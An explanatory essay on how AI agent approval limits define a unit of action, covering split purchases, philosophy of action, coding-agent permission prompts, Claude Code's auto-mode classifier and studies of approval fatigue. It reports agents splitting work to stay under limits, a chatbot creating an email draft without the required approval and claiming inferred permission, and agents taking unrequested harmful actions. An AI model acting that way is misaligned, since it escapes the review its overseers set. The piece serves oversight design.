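# What Counts as One Action When an AI Agent Has an Approval Limit

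## Approval limits and the unit they leave undefined

An approval limit is a size above which an AI agent must get a person's approval before it acts. For example, a company might let an agent buy office supplies by itself but require a manager's approval for any purchase above $1,000. Companies have long set such limits for their staff. *Approval threshold* (Rijo, 2026) gives one definition for both employees and software agents, and uses the example of a $25,000 television advertising buy that exceeds a $20,000 limit.

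An approval limit, such as $1,000, sets an amount but often doesn't say what the amount applies to. An agent that needs $2,000 worth of furniture can place one order or five. Whether it needs the manager's approval depends on whether the limit applies to each order, the day's orders, everything from one shop or the whole furnishing job. The limit's unit is whatever counts as one action, and until someone chooses that unit, software has no definite total to compare with the $1,000.

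### Agents, tool calls and the person who approves

No single definition of an AI agent is generally accepted. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) lists common features instead in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Agents usually plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) defines an agent more compactly as a language model running in a loop with a set of tools, such as tools for sending email or sharing files. At each step the model takes in the history so far and produces either text or a tool call. A tool call is one request to outside software, consisting of a tool and its arguments. For a payment, the arguments would include the payee and the amount.

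The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for, and can approve or refuse what the agent proposes. Escalation means pausing to ask a person to approve a proposed action.

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues (December 2023), argued that some decisions, such as a large, irreversible financial transaction, are too important to delegate if there is even a small chance of error. It left open which interactions should need approval. Official guidance has since adopted the principle. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to prevent agents from carrying out high-impact actions without prior human approval. IMDA gives a payment above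 a predefined amount as an example of a step that needs human involvement, and suggests that users could also set their own amount for purchases. It does not define one payment or one purchase in either case.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) expresses the idea as a formula. The agent should escalate if its probability of success is below a confidence threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds an autonomous spending limit. The third condition is an approval limit in its simplest form. It compares a single cost with the limit, but the formula doesn't specify which costs to include in that number.

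Code has to be more definite. The policy program in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares the rupee value of the action under review with a maximum for that class of action. This is a step-level limit, which applies to each step separately. In practice it matters only for data updates, because the policy sends every order, payment and deletion to a person regardless of value. A company can always avoid defining the unit by having people review everything, but people faced with too many prompts may click "approve" by reflex, which *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) calls approval fatigue.

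In conversation, people infer the unit a limit applies to without noticing. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, which describes an open protocol for purchases by agents, gives the example of a user who asks for two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, close to the stage, for no more than $1,000. A friend would take the $1,000 to cover both tickets, but software that compared each payment with $1,000 would allow two separate purchases at $600 each.

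The choice of unit also affects who decides when approval is needed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that system designers or operators, not the agent, decide when an action needs human approval. A per-payment limit can give the agent part of that decision, because if the agent is free to divide a job into payments, how it divides the job determines whether anyone has to approve it. This can happen even when the agent isn't trying to avoid review. For example, it might pay for desks and chairs separately because it looked for the best price on each.

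The strongest models can handle a budget accurately, so careless arithmetic doesn't explain their difficulty with approval limits. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), three models (Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon) failed only one payment task out of 80 and made no payment or budget errors, although some other models repeatedly accepted dishonest charges. An agent that good with a budget should be able to keep to a limit as written, but it can still spend $2,000 on furniture by placing five orders, each within the limit.

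### Three purchases of $90

*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that buys office supplies for a company. No single purchase may exceed $100 without approval, and total spending may not exceed $250 a day. In one day the agent makes three purchases of $90. Each passes the $100 check, but together they come to $270, which breaks the daily limit. A control that checks purchases one at a time and keeps no total will not detect this.

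Kurady and colleagues call this a compositional policy violation. The term applies only when each step faces just a policy scoped to that step and does its job correctly under it, but the sequence breaks a policy that someone has defined for the whole workflow. An ordinary bug does not qualify. The paper names four types. In authority creep, components that may each reclassify or merge items gradually remove the grounds for sending a case to a more senior person. In threshold laundering, the workflow checks a limit before the total is complete. The third type, the cumulative sum violation, includes the $90 purchases. In context collapse, a chain of accurate summaries drops facts that the final reviewer needed.

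The paper's central claim is that better step-level checks cannot help, and the example shows why. A check given only the current purchase receives the same input three times, $90 for office supplies, so it must return the same answer each time. But the right answers differ, since the first two purchases bring the day's spending to $180 and the third takes it over $250. The check would need the history of earlier purchases to tell the third from the first.

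Lowering the limit on single purchases does not solve the problem either. If the company lowers it from $100 to $80, the agent can still make four $80 purchases, totaling $320, without approval. But a single $90 purchase that fits within the daily budget would now need approval.

Kurady and colleagues prescribe a new check on the total. Software keeps a running total of the steps in a group and compares it with the limit. Commercial products already offer this. Stripe's *Issuing for agents*, a guide to giving agents their own cards, shows a card whose two limits apply to different units, with $100 allowed per transaction and $1,000 per month.

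Splitting means doing in several steps, each under the limit, what would exceed the limit as one step. It can be accidental or deliberate. Earlier research mostly assumed an adversary who breaks up a forbidden task on purpose, and Kurady and colleagues distinguish their work by studying violations that arise in ordinary execution. They point to a precedent in financial regulation, where rules on transaction structuring define the prohibited behaviour over a series of related transactions.

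Their example is easier than the usual case in one respect, though, because the policy already set the larger unit, a day's spending, and only a program to add it up was missing. With only the $100 limit, three purchases of $90 would break no stated rule, and whether the manager should have seen them would depend on what they were. Paper, toner and a birthday cake look like three purchases, while three boxes of parts for a single $270 shelving unit look more like one. A complete record of payments would not settle this, because someone must still decide which payments to add together. Kurady and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their own detector, which gets the wrong total even from a full record when one entity appears under several names or accounts.

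### The five parts of a grouping rule

A grouping rule determines which steps count together, and so gives the limit its unit. The rule has five parts. The first is what it measures, which is usually money but could be files deleted or records changed. The second is the aggregation key, the shared feature that puts steps into one group, such as the same payee. The third is the window, the period over which the steps in a group are added up. The last two are the limit and what happens when the running total crosses it.

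One sample configuration in Stripe's *Issuing spending controls* fills in all five by capping a card at $40 a week in fast-food restaurants. The measure is the amount charged in the card's currency, the key is the combination of card and merchant category, the window is a week, the limit is $40, and the response is to decline a payment that crosses the limit. Declining is stricter than escalating, because no person gets the chance to approve the payment.

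Small changes to the key can matter a good deal. Stripe lets a business attach a limit to a card or to a cardholder. A cardholder's limit applies across all of that person's cards, so splitting purchases between two cards does not double the allowance. A card's limit carries over to any card that replaces it, so replacing a card does not reset the amount already spent.

*AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for payments by agents, uses several windows at once. Its policy engine first checks the amount of the single transaction. Later it adds that amount to the agent's rolling daily, weekly and monthly totals for the same asset, and rejects the request if any total would exceed its limit. The totals include money reserved for payments that have not yet gone through. The engine checks the totals and reserves the new amount in one operation, because otherwise two requests arriving together could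 each pass this check against the same remaining budget.

Stripe's controls and *AESP* also differ in how they handle a payment covered by several rules. Stripe applies the most restrictive limit. *AESP* allows a request if any matching policy permits it, so the principal must avoid issuing a policy that is too broad. Adding a second grouping rule therefore tightens control under Stripe, but may have no effect under *AESP*, or even loosen control.

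The arithmetic is the same in every case. When the agent proposes a step, software adds its size to the sizes of all earlier steps that have the same key and fall inside the window. If the sum exceeds the limit, the rule triggers its response, which for an approval limit is escalation. A step-level limit is the special case in which each group contains one step, so the total is that step's size.

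### Gaps and over-escalation

A grouping rule can go wrong by adding up too little or too much.

A gap is a set of steps that the principal would have wanted to approve as a whole and that together exceed the limit, but the rule never put enough of them in one running total to cross it. One of the steps may have come up for approval by chance, as part of another total. The gap remains, because the principal would have learned nothing about the set from that request.

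Over-escalation is asking for approval only because the rule added up unrelated steps. If the related steps in a running total exceed the limit by themselves, the escalation is justified, even if the total also includes a few unrelated purchases. Asking for approval of a single step above the limit is never over-escalation, even if the principal finds the request annoying.

Both definitions depend on the principal's view of what belongs together. Software may have no access to that view, so it can apply a rule exactly as written and still produce either error, or both.

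### The ledger

Seven purchases made by an office agent over nine days show the two errors. The agent needs the manager's approval for anything above $1,000. The last column gives the purpose of each purchase as the manager would describe it. A payment record would not normally include this.

| No. | Day | Item | Vendor | Budget | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Desk parts | Alder | Facilities | $450 | Meeting room |
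| 2 | 1 | Printer paper | Mart | Facilities | $300 | Routine |
| 3 | 1 | Team lunch | Mart | Events | $350 | Routine |
| 4 | 1 | Keyboards | Mart | IT | $400 | Routine |
| 5 | 4 | Wall screen | Birch | IT | $700 | Meeting room |
| 6 | 8 | Chairs | Cedar | Facilities | $600 | Meeting room |
| 7 | 9 | Installation | Alder | Facilities | $500 | Meeting room |

Purchases 1, 5, 6 and 7 are all for fitting out one meeting room. Together they cost $2,250, and the manager would have wanted to approve them. They come from three vendors and two budgets, as purchases for such jobs often do. Purchases 2, 3 and 4 are routine and unrelated to the room or to one another. They come from the same general store on the same day and total $1,050.

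To keep the results of different rules comparable, we assume that the manager approves every purchase a rule holds back and that the purchase still counts towards later totals. Otherwise each result would depend on a guess about which requests the manager refused.

If each purchase is the unit, the agent never escalates, because the largest purchase, the wall screen, costs $700, well under the limit. The four meeting-room purchases form a gap because they total $2,250, more than twice the limit, without going to the manager. Over-escalation can't occur because the rule never adds purchases together, related or not.

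A lower limit of $425 per purchase would require approval for each of the four meeting-room purchases and none of the three routine ones, but only because of the amounts involved. If the agent had bought the desk parts in two orders of $225, neither would have needed approval, while a $430 order of printer paper would have. Even with the actual amounts, the manager would receive four separate requests over nine days, for desk parts, a screen, some chairs and an installer, and would have to work out for themselves that these were all for one $2,250 room.

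## Why actions do not come in natural units

The manager in the ledger would call the four meeting-room purchases one job. If that were a fact about the purchases, and not just about the manager's view of them, a grouping rule would only have to detect it. Philosophers have argued about how to count actions since the 1950s, so it is reasonable to look for such a fact in their work.

That work addresses two questions. The identity question is whether two descriptions pick out the same action. When the office agent buys the wall screen, it also pays Birch $700 and draws on the IT budget, and those could be three actions or one action described in three ways. The composition question is which actions are parts of a larger one. For example, buying the desk parts, the screen, the chairs and the installation might together be a single action of fitting out a room. Applying an approval limit requires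 an answer to the composition question, but most of the famous arguments are about identity.

### The man at the pump

*Intention* (Anscombe 1957) began the modern argument about the identity of actions with the example of a man pumping water. He moves his arm up and down, which works a pump, which refills the water supply of a house. The water is poisoned, and he knows it, so he is also poisoning the people who live there. Anscombe asked whether he is performing four actions or one, and answered one. Because his hand is on the pump handle, moving his arm is the same action as working the pump. It is also the same action as refilling the supply, because the pipes lead to the house, and as poisoning the household, because the water contains poison.

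Anscombe put these descriptions in order by imagining that someone keeps asking the man "Why?" He is moving his arm to work the pump, working the pump to refill the supply, and refilling the supply to poison the household. Each answer gives a further purpose and so describes the same action more broadly. The question also separates what he does intentionally from what he does without intending to. If his movements scare a squirrel he hasn't noticed, he can reject the question "Why are you scaring the squirrel?" by saying he didn't know he was.

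Davidson reached the same view in an essay first published in 1971 and collected in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), concluding that "we never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature." He imagined a queen who kills the king by moving her hand so that poison pours into his ear. Davidson argued that the killing is the hand movement, described by its result. If the killing were a separate action caused by the hand movement, the queen would have caused herself to kill the king, yet she had nothing left to do once the poison was in his ear. Davidson also denied that the killing is a longer event that starts with the hand movement and ends with the death, because in moving her hand the queen did something that caused the king's death, and doing something that causes a person's death is killing that person.

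Alvin Goldman held the opposite view in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970). Pfeifer's *Actions and Other Events* (1989) explains that Goldman took an act to be an agent's having a property at a time, such as the property of pumping water. Two acts are the same if and only if the agent, the property and the time are all the same. Moving one's arm and poisoning a household are different properties, so the man at the pump performs at least four acts.

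Goldman still had to explain why the four acts seem connected. He proposed that a relation he called generation links acts in a tree. Flipping a switch generates turning on the light because it causes the light to go on. Putting an arm out of a car window generates signalling because of a rule of the road. Jumping 6 feet 3 inches generates outjumping George if George has just jumped 6 feet. Running a mile generates running a mile at eight miles per hour if that was the runner's speed.

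Pfeifer sets out three objections that Goldman and others raised against Davidson. The first uses Davidson's own 1969 test, that events are identical if and only if they have the same causes and effects. Pulling a trigger causes the gun to fire, but it sounds false to say that killing the victim caused the gun to fire. The second concerns the word "by". People turn on a light by flipping a switch, but they don't flip the switch by turning on the light. Identity has no such direction, since if A is identical to B, then B is identical to A. The third concerns time, and it became a separate puzzle.

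The usual complaint against Goldman is that he counts too many acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* points out that if the man pumps water at noon while smiling, he has done three pumpings on Goldman's account, because pumping, pumping at noon and pumping while smiling are three properties. Anscombe compared this to treating the author of *David Copperfield* and the author of *Bleak House* as two men, when both were Dickens. Pfeifer adds that Goldman's causal objection may also apply to his own account. Goldman holds that pulling the trigger generates the killing because the killing consists in the agent's causing the death. But the agent caused the death by pulling the trigger, so it is hard to see what makes the killing an additional act.

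### When a killing happens

Judith Jarvis Thomson presented the puzzle about time in "The Time of a Killing" (1971), and Bennett's "Shooting, Killing, and Dying" (1973) discusses it using a duel. A shoots B at dawn, and B dies of the wound at dusk. At noon A has shot B but not yet killed him, so the shooting and the killing seem to be two different things. But if A also died at dawn, he did nothing to B later in the day, so the killing can't be a second deed he performed after the shooting.

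According to Bennett, Thomson held that no short answer to the question of when A killed B is fully satisfactory, and seemed to infer that a proper answer has to describe movements and their effects without using the word "kill". Bennett thought this conceded too much. In his view, A performed one action, at dawn, which became a killing at dusk, when B died. An action can acquire a new description after it is over, just as a man can become notorious after his death. This fits legal practice, where prosecutors may charge an attacker with assault and change the charge to homicide when the victim dies. Thomson had considered the idea and called it fanciful. The main difficulty with Bennett's view is that at noon one has to say that the killing has occurred but that A hasn't killed anyone yet. Bennett conceded that this sounds peculiar without an explanation.

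Pietroski (1998), in *Actions, Adjuncts, and Agency*, took a middle position. He accepted that Booth's pulling the trigger was the same action as his shooting Lincoln, but argued that words such as "shooting" apply to a complex event that includes the action and various effects of it.

All of these views give the same result for the ledger. For Anscombe and Davidson, buying the screen, paying Birch and drawing on the IT budget are one action. For Goldman they are several acts in one tree. Either way, $700 leaves the company's account once, so a running total of money spent should include it once. Both sides would also count buying a screen from Birch on day 4 and buying chairs from Cedar on day 8 as different actions, because these are separate events rather than two descriptions of the same event. Settling the debate would therefore not determine which of the seven purchases to add together.

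The puzzle about time has a practical counterpart. On day 4 the meeting-room purchases reach $1,150, and the desk parts from day 1 become the first purchase in a job costing more than $1,000. That description wasn't yet true on day 1, and a check then could have flagged it in advance only if the agent or someone else already had a plan for the room.

The question of how to count actions also comes up in court. Pfeifer quotes a case that the philosopher Monroe Beardsley found in a newspaper, about a woman who shot her boyfriend outside a bar in New Jersey. She received ten years for manslaughter, seven for possessing a deadly weapon, and another seven for possessing it with intent to injure. Beardsley asked how the two weapons charges could each deserve a punishment if they weren't two actions. The court could count the offences without answering that question, because the law already defined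 them separately.

### How small doings make up larger ones

Joel Feinberg's accordion effect seems a more promising source of larger units. Feinberg, whom Davidson quotes at length, noticed that we can describe what a person did narrowly or broadly, much as we can squeeze or stretch an accordion. If Jones turns a key, opens a door, startles Smith and thereby kills him, all with the same bodily movements, we can say that Jones turned the key or that he killed Smith. Davidson thought this happens only with agents. If Jones hits a ball with a bat and the ball breaks a window, we say that Jones broke the window, not that the bat did.

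Feinberg wrote of puffing out an action to include an effect, as though the action itself grew. Davidson replied that events that last different lengths of time can't be the same event, so only the description grows. Their disagreement hardly matters for choosing a unit of action, because Davidson also noted that the description can expand without a clear limit.

A bigger problem is that the accordion stretches from one movement to its consequences, but not to other movements. In the ledger, buying the screen is not a consequence of buying the desk parts. Davidson discusses a similar case, in which someone has to load a gun, raise it and aim before hitting a bull's eye. He accepts that these preparatory steps are separate actions, and identifies hitting the bull's eye with the movement that causes the hit. His argument doesn't depend on whether loading, aiming and firing are also parts of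 one larger action.

Michael Thompson did address it, in work published in 2008. He started from what he called naive explanations, which explain one action by another. *Naive and sophisticated action theories* (Speaks 2009) gives the example "I'm breaking those eggs because I'm making an omelette." Breaking the eggs is only part of making the omelette, since the cook also has to melt the butter. These are different actions done at different times, but both are part of the same larger action. The omelette example is much closer to the meeting room case than the man at the pump is.

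Thompson then argued that such parts are themselves intentional actions, and that there is no end to them. Suppose someone intentionally pushes a stone from point α to point ω. It seems they also intentionally pushed it to β, the halfway point. By the same reasoning, they intentionally pushed it to γ, halfway to β, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that others have extended the argument to almost any action by dividing the time it takes instead of the distance.

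One can doubt the later steps. Someone pushing a stone across a field may never have thought of a point one millimetre from the start, and by Anscombe's test they don't act intentionally under a description they are unaware of. That objection might limit how finely the action can be divided, but it doesn't apply to the larger parts. If the person stops to rest at a tree halfway, they know they pushed the stone as far as the tree.

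An action can also continue through a pause, so pauses do not mark where it begins or ends. Someone who takes a break to cook a snack can still be writing a letter, in the ordinary sense. Making an omelette may begin with a look in the fridge and a trip to buy milk. Several philosophers, including Thompson, regard the lines we draw between intending, preparing and making it as largely arbitrary when we consider the activity itself. The office agent bought nothing for the meeting room between day 4 and day 8, but it could still have been fitting out the room on day 6.

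### How far up to go

Thompson's account explains what it would mean for the purchases to be parts of one action, but the question "Why did the agent buy the chairs?" has several equally true answers. It bought them because it was getting furniture, which includes the desk parts and totals $1,050. It was also fitting out the meeting room, which totals $2,250, and keeping the office running, which covers all seven purchases, including the lunch and the printer paper, and totals $3,300.

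Anscombe did think that such a series of questions comes to an end. We can keep asking what someone wants a thing for until they say what makes it desirable, for example that it is pleasant, and then the question no longer makes sense. But the last answer need not mark where one action stops and another begins. If the last answer for the chairs is that people should be comfortable at work, the same answer may well apply to the team lunch.

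The manager stops at the level of the meeting room because that is what they would have wanted to approve or refuse. This is a good reason, but it comes from the manager's job, not from the structure of the action. Another manager, who had approved the room long ago and now worried only about furniture, could reasonably stop one level lower. Any rule that groups steps by purpose therefore needs someone to choose the level.

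Another of Anscombe's examples helps explain why even a complete record of payments leaves that choice open. A man goes round town with a shopping list, while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may match item for item, but if the man's purchases differ from his own list, the mistake is in his shopping, and if they differ from the detective's list, the mistake is in that list. A payment record, like the detective's list, doesn't show which purchases the shopper meant to go together. Even the shopper's own list may not show this, since it could cover one dinner or a month of meals.

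### Starting from the smallest actions

Perhaps one should build up from the smallest unit instead of looking for the largest. Many philosophers have believed in basic actions, which a person does directly and not by doing something else. The man poisons the household by pumping, and pumps by moving his arm, but he seems to move his arm directly. The main argument for basic actions is that if doing anything always required doing something else, the regress would be endless and nobody could ever begin. For the office agent, the obvious counterpart is a single tool call.

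It is hard to say which actions are basic. Candidates have included moving a finger, tying one's shoes and merely trying to do something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three senses of "basic", and a baseball pitch can be basic in one sense but not another. The pitch may be basic in the sense that the pitcher knows no simpler way to do it, since they might be unable to make the same arm movement without throwing. But it isn't basic in the sense of involving no means, because the pitcher pitches by moving their arm. Whether it is basic in a causal sense depends on whether the arm movement is a separate action that causes the pitch, which brings back the identity question.

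Davidson's view creates another difficulty, because if hitting the bull's eye is the same event as moving a finger, that event is basic under one description and not under another. Davidson concluded that basic actions aren't a distinct class, since every action is basic under some description. *Action and Aberration* likewise argues that "basic" applies to things people do, such as raising an arm, and should never have been applied to particular events. And if Thompson was right about the stone, no action that takes time is basic in the sense of involving no smaller intentional action as a means.

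A defender of basic actions can fairly reply that an engineer doesn't need to settle the metaphysics and can stipulate that each payment is the smallest unit. That works, but it doesn't help with a limit on totals, because dividing an amount doesn't change its sum. The chairs add $600 to a running total whether the agent pays for them once or in six payments of $100, provided that all the payments go into the same total. If they go into different totals, knowing that each payment was a basic action doesn't combine them. The smallest unit would matter for a limit on the number of actions, such as five payments a day, because splitting a payment would then use up more of the allowance.

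Applying the limit to the smallest unit is no better, since that is the per-purchase limit that the meeting room purchases passed under. The purchases have to be grouped somehow, and the seven in the ledger can form 127 groups, including groups of one. Only 21 of these stay within $1,000: the seven single purchases and 14 of the pairs. The other 106 exceed it, including every group of three or more, because even the three cheapest purchases come to $1,050. The meeting room is one of those 106 groups, and so is the unrelated set of paper, lunch and keyboards. A list of basic actions would contain the same seven purchases and give no reason to prefer either group over the other.

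## The units agent products use, and how reviewers respond to them

An engineer can define the unit of action freely but has to choose one, because an agent that needs approval must pause somewhere and show a person something. Most of the evidence about this choice comes from coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a user's computer. Whether they ask for approval usually depends on the kind of action, not on a dollar amount, but the people who supervise them have the same difficulty as the ledger manager in judging a large job from the pieces the software shows them.

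### From a single command to a whole session

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 pause during a task to ask for approval. The most common unit is a single command, a line of text that tells the computer to run a program. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks about one command at a time, as do Cursor, Windsurf and GitHub's Copilot CLI. ChatGPT Actions, which connects ChatGPT to outside services, asks about each tool call. An agent can put several commands into one tool call, for example to open a folder, delete a file in it and upload another.

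Larger units are less common. A batch combines several related operations in one request, and the survey's only example is a research system, IsolateGPT. When Claude Code asks to edit a file, it shows a file diff, which marks the lines it wants to add or remove. Devin, another coding agent, asks for approval twice, first of a plan and later of the finished code changes. Copilot CLI also lets a user give permission once for a whole session.

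The table applies these units to the ledger, supposing for the batch that the agent bundles each day's purchases.

| Unit | What the person decides on | What the office manager would see |
|---|---|---|
| Command or tool call | One operation, just before it runs | Seven requests, the largest for $700 |
| Batch | Several operations together | One request for the four purchases of day 1, $1,500 |
| File diff | Changes to a document | A shopping list with the new items marked |
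| Plan | Intended steps, before the work starts | "Fit out the meeting room", about $2,250 |
| Session | Whatever the agent does until the session ends | One request before the first of seven purchases, which will total $3,300 |

Wang and colleagues found that the rarest approval units, diffs and plans, have the most informative displays. A diff shows every changed line, and a plan describes the work in ordinary language. But the typical prompt shows the raw text of one command, and some products ask the user to allow an action with almost no context.

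The survey also lists what makes a system pause for approval. Some systems ask about every action. Others ask when a command matches a dangerous pattern, when an action would leave a sandbox (a restricted area of the computer), when the estimated risk is high, or when the agent's confidence is low. None of these triggers depends on a running total, so a person can approve a hundred small deletions without being told that together they remove most of a project.

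Users often can't choose the unit either. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that they tended towards extremes. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action that needed a permission, and the researchers found no way to approve in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, gave them no chance to approve or refuse anything, even when it opened a Gmail account. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, offered automatic review by a model, but only for all the tools in a session at once.

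In one case, the researchers set Anthropic's Claude chatbot to require approval for creating email drafts, and it created one without asking. When they asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but if this one was right, the unit had expanded from a single tool call to everything the request seemed to imply.

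### One line of commands, counted two ways

According to Wang and colleagues, no production system in April 2026 trusted a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, except for users who had chosen another default (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network.

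Auto mode does keep one running total, the number of blocked actions. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In grouping-rule terms, the measure is the number of blocks, the session is both the key and the window, and the response is escalation.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes what the classifier counts as one action. Programmers can join commands with `&&`, which runs each command only if the one before it succeeded, and the classifier treats the whole chain as one action. It evaluates a script by the commands the script will run, not the short line that starts it. If the agent writes a program to a file and then runs the file, the classifier evaluates the program. This is meant to stop an agent from hiding a dangerous operation inside a harmless-looking one.

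According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code instead divides the same chain into separate commands before it applies a user's permission rules. A rule might allow every command beginning with `npm test`, which runs a project's tests. The chain runs without a prompt only if every part is acceptable by itself. A rule that forbids a command, or always asks about it, takes effect if any part matches. When a user approves a chain and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needed approval.

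Both choices make sense, because a permission rule and the classifier do different jobs. A permission rule only matches text. If Claude Code compared the rule with the whole line, permission for `npm test` might also cover `npm test && rm -rf project`, which runs the tests and then deletes a folder. Dividing the line into separate commands keeps permission for one from extending to another.

The classifier has to predict what the line will do, and some commands are harmful only in combination. Suppose one command copies a password file to `notes.txt` and the next uploads `notes.txt` to a public website. A reviewer who saw only the second command would think the agent was sharing some notes.

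Combinations of commands also cause trouble for permission rules. Claude Code lets an agent change folders and run read-only commands in git, a program that tracks versions of files, without asking for approval. But it asks when the agent does both together and the folder is new, because running git there can start other programs stored in that folder. Anthropic had to add this exception by hand, since splitting the line and checking each command separately would have missed the problem.

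If an approval limit used the classifier's rule, the result would depend on how the agent typed its orders. If the office agent bought the paper, lunch and keyboards with three commands on one line, they would count as a single $1,050 action and go to the manager, which would be over-escalation. The same purchases would go through if the commands were on three separate lines. The four meeting-room purchases were made on different days, so they would never share a line. The classifier receives earlier tool calls and the user's messages, so it might detect that the purchases were related, but Anthropic doesn't describe any step that adds up their amounts.

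### What people approve and what they catch

People approve commands far more often than plans. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Anthropic had earlier reported a 93% approval rate for prompts.

The percentages alone don't establish that people review plans carefully and commands carelessly. If nearly all the commands were safe, approving nearly all of them was correct. Besides being larger than commands, plans are in ordinary language, arrive before the work starts and come up less often. Rejecting a plan may just mean asking for a better draft, while refusing a command interrupts work under way. A fair test of how the unit affects review would show people the same work in pieces and as a whole, and Anthropic hasn't reported one.

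Anthropic ran an experiment on whether people notice dangerous commands. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what was presented to them as a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but nothing dangerous ran either way.

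Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only 6 that the classifier had allowed, so if either could stop a command, they would have stopped 943 and let 110 through.

The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

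Anthropic published this study of its own product to explain why it was making that product the default. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a careless click and less reason to know what a normal command looked like. Anthropic does not say whether it assigned the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If it did not, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The experiment also used only one unit, the command, so it provides evidence about repeated prompts but not about whether the same testers would have noticed the danger in a plan or a batch.

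Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion but have different weaknesses. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

The classifier's 89% was also measured on clearly dangerous commands. In an earlier Anthropic test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what a user authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as consent. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. A wrong block usually does little harm, because the agent tries another approach without interrupting anyone. Anthropic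 still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Independent evidence on approval fatigue

Researchers outside Anthropic have also found that many people don't read prompts carefully. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their diligence, so the true figures may be worse.

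However, about three-quarters of them said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. That is a reasonable way to use limited attention, but it fails when an agent splits one action into several requests. None of the office agent's four purchases for the meeting room, including the desk parts, is unexpected or obviously risky.

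In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and judged that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the reports, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. These counts don't measure how often review fails, because people rarely publish a report when an agent behaves well.

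The length of a prompt is a poor guide to the size of the action. In one of their examples, Codex requested approval to run a dense one-line script that checked for a file, edited it and searched the result. The script's only effect was to replace one word. By contrast, the command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows everything in `setup.py` to run.

Fatigue may not be the whole problem. An experiment by Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, gives some reason to doubt that people review each prompt better when they see fewer of them. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. A second saw only the 10 actions that a model had referred to them,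 including all 7 that went too far. A third first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, with the options "allow", "ask" and "never".

| Group | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model chose what to refer | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Set standing rules first | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People with standing rules saw about 40% fewer prompts than those who had to review every action, but they blocked fewer of the unrequested actions. They had mostly chosen "ask", and when the assistant asked, they tended to agree. For example, among those who were asked about an unrequested $25 airport lounge pass, 61% of the people with standing rules approved it, compared with 32% of those who reviewed every action.

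Yan's groups differed in several ways, so the result doesn't show that reducing prompts causes worse review. It also doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding about long sessions, because nobody in Yan's study saw more than 18 prompts. But it suggests that removing unnecessary prompts isn't enough to make people scrutinise the rest. Setting a rule may have made later requests seem partly decided already, although Yan didn't test that explanation.

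### How often an agent should ask

One can also calculate how often users should check an agent's work. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, first watched eight people supervise agents. To deal with errors, the participants usually checked the result, then looked back for the mistake, corrected it and had the agent redo the work that followed. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but checking every step was no better, and one of them said, "I'd rather do it myself."

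The researchers used this pattern to build a model that places checks to minimise the total expected time. Each check takes time even when nothing is wrong, but with fewer checks, an early mistake can spoil more of the later work.

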